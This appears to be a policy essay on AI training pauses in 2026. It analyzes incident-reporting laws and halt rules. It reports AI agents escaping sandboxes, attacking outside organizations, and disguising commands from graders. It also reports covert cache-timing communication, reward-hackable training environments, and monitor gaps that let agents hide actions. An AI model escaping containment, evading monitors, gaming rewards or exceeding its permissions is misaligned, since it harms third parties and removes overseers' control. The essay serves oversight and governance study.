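In its statement, Anthropic said it was working to restore access as soon as possible but gave no condition for lifting the order. The UK's AISI was testing Mythos 5 in late July, so at least some foreign nationals could use that model again within about seven weeks. By August 31 Anthropic was writing about customers who used Fable 5 and partners with access to Mythos 5, so the general suspension had lasted less than twelve weeks.

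The harshest measure of 2026 for customers followed a feared misuse with no publicly known victim. The Hugging Face break-in did have a victim, but its only effect on OpenAI's customers was a later release date for the next model.

### OpenAI's two reasons for slowing down

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned RL run longer, until August 28, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued throughout (Fortune, 2026).

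The pause was only partly a response to autonomous misbehavior. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced it on August 18, cited both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI added that rapid progress in its internal research had made stronger safeguards more urgent.

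Astra was not involved in the break-in, and OpenAI would have slowed the model's development anyway because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the company's own rules required. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

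The dates roughly separate the two causes. OpenAI stopped its models from running code right after the incident. It began requiring monitoring of all Astra's tool use on August 7, the day it decided that Astra might be Critical. A spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. The incident therefore probably explains most of the two-week pause, and Astra's capabilities explain at least part of the longer delays.

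OpenAI was also guarding Astra against malicious users, so someone who thinks only AI misbehavior should halt development can cite the two-week pause, but not the whole slowdown.

### Anthropic's partial pauses

On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) compared the two companies' measures.

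Anthropic stopped outside organizations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused the RL environments (simulated tasks, with tools and scoring, in which a model trains) that it considered riskier. By August 31 the tests and most of the training had resumed. Some environments were still paused, pending human review or better monitoring software.

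This pause was narrower than OpenAI's, and Anthropic did not cite a capability threshold as a reason for it. Anthropic had just found that Claude had broken into three organizations, and AISI had reported the unauthorized actions of Mythos 5. The pause is the closest thing in 2026 to one over misbehavior alone. It is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had told Axios, unless the company meant that its guardrails covered everything except the environments it had paused.

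### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's second pause followed a smaller failure. On September 20, a research model in training found a gap in the filter meant to block internet addresses and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed.

The public learned of the pause five days later, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' behavior on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the two announcements together. In one case agents found developer keys for Education Department data, and in another they copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission to another site. Neither case seems to have exposed anything confidential. OpenAI later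 tied the pause to the escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted the company as saying that it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after stopping, which means the pause began on the day of the escape.

Nobody appears to have been hurt, yet this pause was at least as broad as the one after Hugging Face, so the extent of the damage can't explain how much OpenAI stopped. The escape was evidence that the earlier repairs had not been enough, because it came 23 days after the company had restarted its largest run under stricter security.

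Later that month OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI made the decision on September 28 because its researchers had raised safety concerns, and it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. Keeping a finished model from customers is sensible if it would also exceed its instructions while working for them, so autonomous misbehavior can justify withholding a product as well as pausing training.

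### A delay without an incident

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before RL, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

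The delay guards against both kinds of harm because better alignment makes misbehavior less likely and better security keeps the model away from people who would misuse it. Anthropic has also held back general release of some newer models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's critical post on techtrenches.dev. That hold is over misuse alone, and Anthropic chose it in advance, whereas the government imposed the one in June.

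Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable. This wait, the only stop of the year that recurs on a schedule, does not apply to work on alignment and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could become longer.

| Event | Kind | Who decided | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting |
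|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Fable 5 jailbreak, June | Feared misuse | US government | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers | Under 12 weeks | None in Anthropic's statement |
| Persistent model got around its sandbox, reported July | Autonomous misbehavior | OpenAI | Internal access to that model | Ended by July 20, with limits | New tests, more training and a monitor |
| Hugging Face break-in, July, and Astra's possible Critical rating, August | Autonomous misbehavior and capability | OpenAI | RL for models meant for release; the largest RL run | Two weeks; until August 28 | Stricter security and evidence of alignment |
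| Break-ins by Claude and AISI's findings, July and August | Autonomous misbehavior | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests; riskier RL | Several weeks; some RL for longer | Monitoring, reviewed environments and rules for testers |
| Escape during training, September | Autonomous misbehavior | OpenAI | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Autonomous misbehavior | OpenAI | Its release | Open-ended | None announced |
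| No incident, November | Precaution against both | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model; general release of some new models | At least six weeks; open-ended | Better alignment and security; better misuse classifiers |

### What each stop repaired

No fix was announced for Fable 5 in connection with its withdrawal. Anthropic defended its existing safeguards and described the order as a misunderstanding. Developers routinely fix jailbreaks while a model is on sale, so even if this one needed fixing, the withdrawal would have been useful mainly as protection until the fix was ready.

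OpenAI made much larger changes during its August pause. Before July it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, but afterwards it required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors now read the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI also isolated its agents more strictly and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, such as the kind of store the July agents had escaped through.

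A company can write monitoring software without pausing anything, but OpenAI's pause kept unmonitored agents from running while it wrote the software. That is a good reason to stop only the work that new safeguards don't yet cover. OpenAI roughly followed that rule by letting each piece of work resume once it met the new standard, and it moved its safety research to that standard first.

The monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Over ten weeks, that equals the computing power used in two weeks of that activity, and the monitoring continues for as long as training does.

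The August repairs also left gaps. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI had kept some outside connections for measurement, logging and authentication. When the company later had teams of AI agents attack its defenses, the agents found flaws in almost all of those services. They also escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that some communicated by changing data in a processor's cache, a small fast memory, and timing how long it took to load.

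Before restarting, OpenAI patched the flaws, improved its shutdown systems and cut frontier training off from the internet. It built an offline collection of web pages for agents to practice on. It says live internet access isn't necessary for training or for most evaluations. If that is right, it could have cut the connection in July without a second pause. It will consider restoring access once its safeguards justify it, but has not said what safeguards would be enough.

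OpenAI did not need a pause to attack its own defenses either. Anthropic had been using its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since developing Claude Mythos Preview months earlier. A pause does free computing power for such testing, and OpenAI used a great deal of it.

OpenAI's agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though a more difficult one may exist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

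Anthropic's repairs were similar. It built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, and it moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes. It asked its outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable and to tell the model what it must not do, rather than what it supposedly can't do. Before a series of tests, they were also asked to have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. A pause on outside testing was probably necessary, since those tests had let Claude reach real companies and these precautions depended on other organizations.

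### Where the misbehavior begins

In April, before any of the summer's disclosures, Anthropic froze all changes to the RL environments it used in training because its staff were producing environments faster than they could check them. The freeze lasted roughly a month. It addressed the problem closer to its source than better containment does, since containment leaves the model unchanged. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could collect by cheating, and readmitted each flagged environment only after fixing it.

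Anthropic later tested what such faults can do by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulated exercises, with another AI model playing the outside world, the trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked third parties. To satisfy a grading program, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. The same flawed training had made the model more likely to misbehave by itself and more willing to give the kind of help a terrorist would want. All of this happened in simulation, and none of Anthropic's publicly available models in the comparison behaved as badly.

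A freeze on new environments therefore addresses the right problem, and a company can do it without stopping all training. But it didn't prevent Mythos 5 from attacking outsiders in AISI's tests three months later. Anthropic admits that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty environments, and suspects that these flaws contributed to its incidents. It also thinks the effort may have prevented worse incidents, which is hard to check.

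Improving alignment also requires training models. OpenAI used smaller runs to collect evidence about its models' behavior while it held back the largest one, and a complete stop would have prevented that. After its incidents, Anthropic added tests for the same misbehavior, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The company still has difficulty identifying the most worrying behavior before a release.

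Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the pauses have been far too short to solve alignment. In his view, companies can fix a network in two or six weeks, but researchers won't learn how to align a superhuman AI in that time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. The fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly to networks and monitors, and the companies' own accounts give no reason to think that the alignment problem is solved.

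### The price of pausing in a hurry

Some people who favor slowing down think pausing after incidents is not enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but wanted companies to act before the next loss of control.

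A company that pauses after an accident tends to fix whatever caused it. OpenAI closed many of the openings that its July investigation had exposed, kept others that seemed useful, and had another escape within weeks of restarting. A planned review might have started by listing every connection, but that is speculative, since OpenAI did test its defenses in August and did its most thorough search during a pause that an incident had triggered.

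Stopping tests also means losing information, which in Anthropic's case would have come from independent testers. Safety work can also suffer when a company stops running its models. OpenAI partly avoided this by giving safety projects priority in its new environments.

If finding an incident leads to a pause, a company also has a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its break-ins because it searched its old test records after OpenAI's disclosure, and several weeks of delay followed. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. It is unclear when Google found out, so the case doesn't prove concealment. A pause on a fixed schedule, like Anthropic's 14 days, doesn't discourage companies from looking for or reporting problems in this way, because it happens whether or not anyone reports one.

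A company that pauses loses ground to its competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called his company's postponed launches "costly delays". He also wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. The pressure to restart grows every day, and the people under that pressure decide when the safeguards are good enough.

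Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a planned pause happened. According to techtrenches.dev, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day in January when pretraining starts. The same post noted that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and inferred from the legal penalties for false statements that the company really had moved something. After an incident, the public at least knows what went wrong and can ask whether the company has fixed it. OpenAI's September pause had a specific failure to correct and ended with a test of the defenses, whereas Anthropic alone will judge whether its next model is secure and aligned enough to begin pretraining.

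## How laws and company rules classify the two, and how a halt rule could

In 2026, companies made almost all the decisions to stop work. The one exception was the government order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which rested on export controls rather than a law about AI incidents. California and the European Union already had rules on serious incidents involving frontier models, and New York had passed a law that takes effect in January 2027. These rules mostly require developers to report incidents. They sometimes treat human misuse and autonomous misbehavior differently, and the difference can depend on a few words in the text.

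### What California and New York count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The legislature's findings mention risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". The definitions, which appear in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), are less balanced between the two.

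A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

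The definition therefore covers misuse by someone seeking a weapon, but it doesn't list expert help with a cyberattack. If a group ran a campaign the way GTG-1002 did, approving each escalation, and caused $2 billion in damage, the campaign might not meet the definition, although the same attack by unsupervised agents would. However, a regulator could argue that reading a model's findings for two minutes isn't "meaningful" supervision. The wording also ignores who chose the goal, so an attack would probably count even if a spy ordered it, as long as the spy didn't supervise it afterward.

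Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three involve actual harm: death or injury from unauthorized access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from one of the catastrophic risks. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that only this fourth kind works as a trigger before anyone has confirmed harm. It applies only to misbehavior, so the law is slightly more sensitive to a misbehaving model than to a misused one.

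Even so, the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify. It injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so it could only count as the fourth kind. Some of the agents disguised their commands because they thought the grading program would read their transcripts. A lawyer could argue about whether a grading program is "monitoring" and whether a hacking test is designed to bring out deception. California would probably not require reports on the other three events considered here, GTG-1002, the Fable 5 jailbreak and the unauthorized actions in AISI's July tests. In the most serious of AISI's cases, Mythos 5 deceived a stranger rather than its developer.

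A developer that must report an incident has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

These duties don't require a company to stop anything, but SB 53 can bind a company to its own promise to stop. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A company that promised a pause in its framework and then didn't pause would break the law and could face a civil penalty. But the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, as Delaney and colleagues note. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

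New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as published by the New York State Senate (2026), uses nearly identical definitions. It gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. The governor signed the bill on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act also lets a new state office write further rules, so New York could still clarify what "meaningful" supervision means.

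### What the European code counts

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

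The chapter lists loss of control, offensive hacking, weapons and large-scale manipulation as separate risks, but developers have to assess and reduce all four by the same procedure. Elsewhere it merges the two kinds of incident. It defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", which puts a disgruntled employee in the same category as a model that copies itself out of the company. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model directly or indirectly led to, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", so the same deadline applies whether a person steals the model or the model copies itself out.

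GTG-1002 and the Hugging Face break-in would both count as cyberattacks under this wording. The five days start when the developer learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the breach. The first report covers the events, the harm and the developer's response. The root-cause analysis can follow up to 60 days after the incident ends. That order fits what happened in July, when OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible long before anyone could explain why.

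The code also comes closer than either American law to requiring a halt. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, they must act before proceeding, for example by restricting or recalling the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again. This can require them to pause training, whether the danger comes from criminals or from the model.

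But the developer writes the criteria and applies them. For the four named risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do. They may optionally consider its "propensities", meaning how it tends to behave. If a company used only capability tiers, its model could break into another business and still be in the same tier as before. The code partly makes up for this by treating serious incidents and near misses, including those involving "similar models", as grounds for reviewing the whole framework. The July break-in may therefore have given OpenAI's competitors a reason to review their own frameworks too.

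The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026, and its powers include recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall wouldn't have affected the research model behind most of the July attack, because that model was never on sale.

| Text | Misuse that counts | Misbehavior that counts | Deadline for a first report | Can it stop training? |
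|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Help with weapons; weight theft that injures someone | Unsupervised attacks and crimes; evading control; deceiving the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Only if the developer's own framework does |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Only if the developer's own framework does |
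| EU code | Any that leads to a listed harm | Any that leads to a listed harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |

### What the companies promise

These laws depend heavily on the developers' own frameworks. Delaney and colleagues found that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all recognize both autonomous misbehavior and misuse by insiders.

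OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that can withstand "both malicious actors (either internal or external) and model misalignment risks". In the April 2025 version, examples of safeguards against malicious users include making models harder to jailbreak, monitoring their use, and giving more access to people OpenAI trusts. Examples of safeguards against a misaligned model include training it to follow its developer's values and instructions, overseeing its work, and limiting what the surrounding system lets it do.

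Under OpenAI's framework, a model's capability can stop its training. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the level it calls High. At the Critical level, it must have them in place during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

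As of July, OpenAI had not rated any model Critical for cybersecurity, so the halt clause would not have applied to the research model for its hacking. OpenAI shut that model down because of what it had done. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, when it also slowed Astra's development because the model might have reached the Critical level. Axios reported that most of the document dated to 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The new thresholds may well be better, but a company isn't tightly bound by a rule it can revise just as the rule starts to apply.

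Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved away from automatic pauses. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, includes a capability threshold for models with "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", covering what a model might do on its own inside a company. But Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's pauses later that year probably exceeded what its policy required. Its main defenses against misuse, filters and account bans, don't stop training.

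Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels for misuse and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. It addresses misuse mainly by protecting a model's weights from theft and putting safeguards in place before release. It relies on monitoring to address misalignment, and gives examples of safeguards for important internal uses "where there is significant risk of the model undermining human control". These measures limit where a model goes and what it can do, and a company can apply all of them while it trains its next model.

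All three companies prepare separately for malicious users and misaligned models, but OpenAI's framework has the clearest rule for halting development, and that rule is the same for both.

### Pausing after a failed test

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed such a rule for the whole industry. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people, finding security flaws or designing biological weapons, and pause whenever a model failed. The rule would apply regardless of who might use these capabilities, because malicious people could misuse them and AI systems could also use them inadvertently.

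A developer whose model failed would stop training and releasing it and similar models, restrict access to similar models already on sale, and stop publishing related research. It would then notify the other developers, who would do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the developer would isolate the failed model, find out why it failed and try to make it safer. Work would resume only when the model met set safety thresholds.

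Coordinated pausing combines a deployment suspension with a training pause and extends both to competitors. It avoids the attribution problem because there is no unknown culprit to identify when a model fails a test. It also reduces the competitive disadvantage of pausing, since competitors have to pause too. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level, it slowed down alone. Under this scheme, its competitors would have had to stop work on any similar model.

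Alaga and Schuett left the most difficult definitions open. They wanted the danger threshold to be very high because a pause is intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models would pass. They also didn't define which models are "similar". A narrow definition would let competitors continue, while a broad one could stop most frontier development after every failure. Their proposal would also require participating developers to stop publishing the weights of frontier models.

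Enforcement could come from public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor who notifies everyone, or a legal requirement. Agreements between competitors to stop work can violate antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett considered a major obstacle. An auditor might reduce that problem, and a legal requirement could resolve it. In a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent agreed that labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

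In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking the kind of test that is supposed to trigger a pause. A scheme that depends on dangerous-capability tests therefore needs safe places to run them.

### When other countries need to know

Gomez and colleagues looked at a different decision, whether an incident calls for an international response. They proposed eight criteria for officials to work through in order, including whether AI was a cause, whether the incident belongs to an excluded area, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders, and whether it was irreversible. Each case ends in one of three outcomes: escalate (countries need to coordinate), alert (sharing information or offering support), or discard.

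Three kinds of incident go straight to escalation even if nobody has confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. Small incidents with a common cause can count together, and near misses can lead to an alert.

The researchers considered 27 possible factors and left out intent. They argued that countries don't need to know it to decide whether to coordinate, and that officials can rarely establish it when an incident first comes to light. They took this approach from global health, where countries have to report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. They also left out how autonomous the AI system was, since loss of control is already on the short list.

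Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. They classified GTG-1002 as "escalate" and the agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer as "alert", so the autonomous case ranked below the human-directed one. They classified an alleged plot to use the poison ricin as "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. It is unclear which item on the short list GTG-1002 met, since its human operators had chosen the targets. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently.

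They wrote before the summer's events. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as an "escalate" for loss of developer control, and AISI's July incident as at least an "alert" because it was a near miss.

Their reason for leaving out intent is convincing for this purpose. Health officials can isolate patients and warn neighboring countries before they know whether someone released a germ on purpose. But preventing another release depends on the cause, because a deliberate release is a matter for the police, while a leak means the laboratory has to change. Deciding whether to halt AI development is more like preventing another release. An official can call other governments without knowing who directed an attack, but needs to know that to decide whether to close an account or stop a training run.

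### Three possible halt rules

These laws and proposals suggest three ways to write a halt rule. The simplest depends only on severity. If a model contributes to harm above a set size, its developer suspends the model and pauses training, regardless of who directed the harm. Under the second, misuse leads to tighter access, while misbehavior leads to a pause in training and internal testing. The third depends on capability. If a test or an incident shows that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer stops development until it has safeguards against both malicious users and the model itself.

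The results depend on the thresholds. The table assumes a low threshold for severity, namely a confirmed break-in at an outside organization. For capability, it uses OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity.

| Event | Severity alone | Separate tracks | Demonstrated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude for all customers; Anthropic's training | The attackers' accounts | Probably nothing |
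| Hugging Face break-in | GPT-5.6 Sol for all customers; OpenAI's training | OpenAI's training and internal tests | Probably nothing in July; Astra's development in August |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | Nothing | Whatever access the jailbreak had opened | Nothing, on the evidence Anthropic saw |
| AISI's July incident | Nothing | Anthropic's training and internal tests | Nothing new |
| Where it misfires | Stops too much after GTG-1002; ignores near misses | Needs a finding about intent; could apply constantly | Overlooks how a model behaves |

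### Severity alone

Under California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, none of the four events would have triggered a halt, based on the reported harm. The lower threshold treats GTG-1002 and the break-in the same, as people who weigh all harm equally would want. But after GTG-1002, it would have taken Claude Code away from every programmer who used it and stopped Anthropic's training, even though banning the group's accounts was enough to cut them off. After the July attack, it would have withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol from customers who had no part in the attack.

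Whether the rule applies can also depend on luck. The maintainer in the AISI case rejected the malicious change, so nobody was hurt and the rule would not have applied. If he had accepted it, the rule might have stopped Anthropic's training, even though Mythos 5 would have behaved the same way.

Such a rule could be less crude if it borrowed from European financial regulation. Banks and other financial firms have to report computer failures based on several measures, including whether a failure affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted more than 24 hours, and they have to add up related failures with the same cause. Gomez and colleagues recommend grouping AI incidents in a similar way. By November 2026, models from four developers had been involved in incidents with real targets. A severity rule that combined incidents could cover such a series even if each one were too small to count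 alone, though it still couldn't take effect until after the damage.

### Separate tracks

The second rule fits GTG-1002 and Hugging Face best. It would have let Anthropic keep training in the first case and stopped OpenAI's training in the second. Of the three rules, only this one could have prevented the July break-in by responding to an earlier incident. By July 4, OpenAI had found that its agents had taken over the package store. If the rule covered unauthorized actions inside a company, OpenAI would have had to pause a week before the attack instead of resuming its cyber tests.

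A rule that sensitive could be almost impossible to work under. Claude broke into real organizations in about 1 in 23,500 of the test runs Anthropic first reviewed. If the same rate applied elsewhere, a developer launching 30,000 agents at a time should expect about one break-in per launch, and smaller violations are presumably more common. The rule would need a middle threshold, such as an agent taking control of a system outside its task, which would still have covered the package store.

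The rule also depends on classifying the incident correctly, which can take months and often requires the developer's records. A developer that wanted to keep training would have a reason to blame an outsider. In cases like the Nx attack, where criminals took over other people's AI assistants, the outsider would in fact be to blame. To remove the incentive, the rule could treat an incident as misbehavior until the developer showed otherwise, at least when the agents were running on the developer's own computers.

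In the AISI incident, pausing Anthropic's training under this rule would have delayed Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which attacked outsiders far less often in AISI's later exercises, while leaving Mythos 5 available to its invited customers. A better rule would restrict the misbehaving model until its behavior is fixed, and let the developer continue training aimed at fixing it.

In the Fable 5 case, the rule classifies the problem correctly but doesn't specify how far to tighten access. "Tighter access" could mean adding a filter or withdrawing the model from everyone. The government chose withdrawal because of a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, had turned up only minor flaws. The rule would need to require restrictions that match what the jailbreak makes possible.

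### Demonstrated capability

The third rule can apply before anyone is hurt and without knowing anyone's intent. OpenAI slowed Astra in August under its version of the rule, before any known misuse of the model and without any misbehavior by it. The rule also leads to a sensible result for Fable 5, since a jailbreak that reveals nothing new isn't a reason to stop.

GTG-1002 probably fell short of the threshold, because Claude relied mostly on public tools and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to judge, because OpenAI's definition describes what a single model can do and about 700 agents attacked together. Developers that test one agent at a time may underestimate what a group can do, so a capability rule should also cover groups.

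The main fault of a rule based only on ability is that it treats equally capable models alike, even if one misbehaves far more often. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders about 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is presumably at least as capable, so the rule would restrict it as much as Mythos 5. This would seem absurd to someone who thinks autonomous misbehavior is the main reason to halt, but perhaps not to someone more worried about misuse, since a spy who got past the safeguards could use either model.

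### Asking which safeguard failed

Ortega proposes counting any event that weakens a developer's written safety argument as an incident, which could avoid the question of who directed the event. GTG-1002 weakened the claim that Claude would refuse to help attackers, and the events of July 4 weakened the claim that OpenAI's agents couldn't escape their sandbox. AISI's tests weakened the claim that Mythos 5 would respect limits, and the Fable 5 jailbreak weakened a claim about its safeguards, though perhaps only slightly.

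The response would then depend on which safeguard had failed and what could replace it. After GTG-1002, Anthropic could replace the failed safeguard by banning the accounts and improving its detection. On July 4, OpenAI could close one hole but had little reason to believe it was the only one, so it should have kept the tests stopped. In these two cases, this approach gives roughly the same results as separate tracks, without anyone having to prove intent. It could also justify a halt over misuse if attackers kept defeating every new safeguard.

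Ortega would let a government agency require changes at every relevant developer, not only the one that had the incident. This would have helped in July, when other companies were testing models in similar ways, although the proposal would first have to be extended to internal models. The proposal also relies on developers to write claims that an incident could disprove, such as "Our agents cannot reach the internet from this test." An agency would therefore have to reject vague claims, such as "we take reasonable precautions," before a model was released or a test began.
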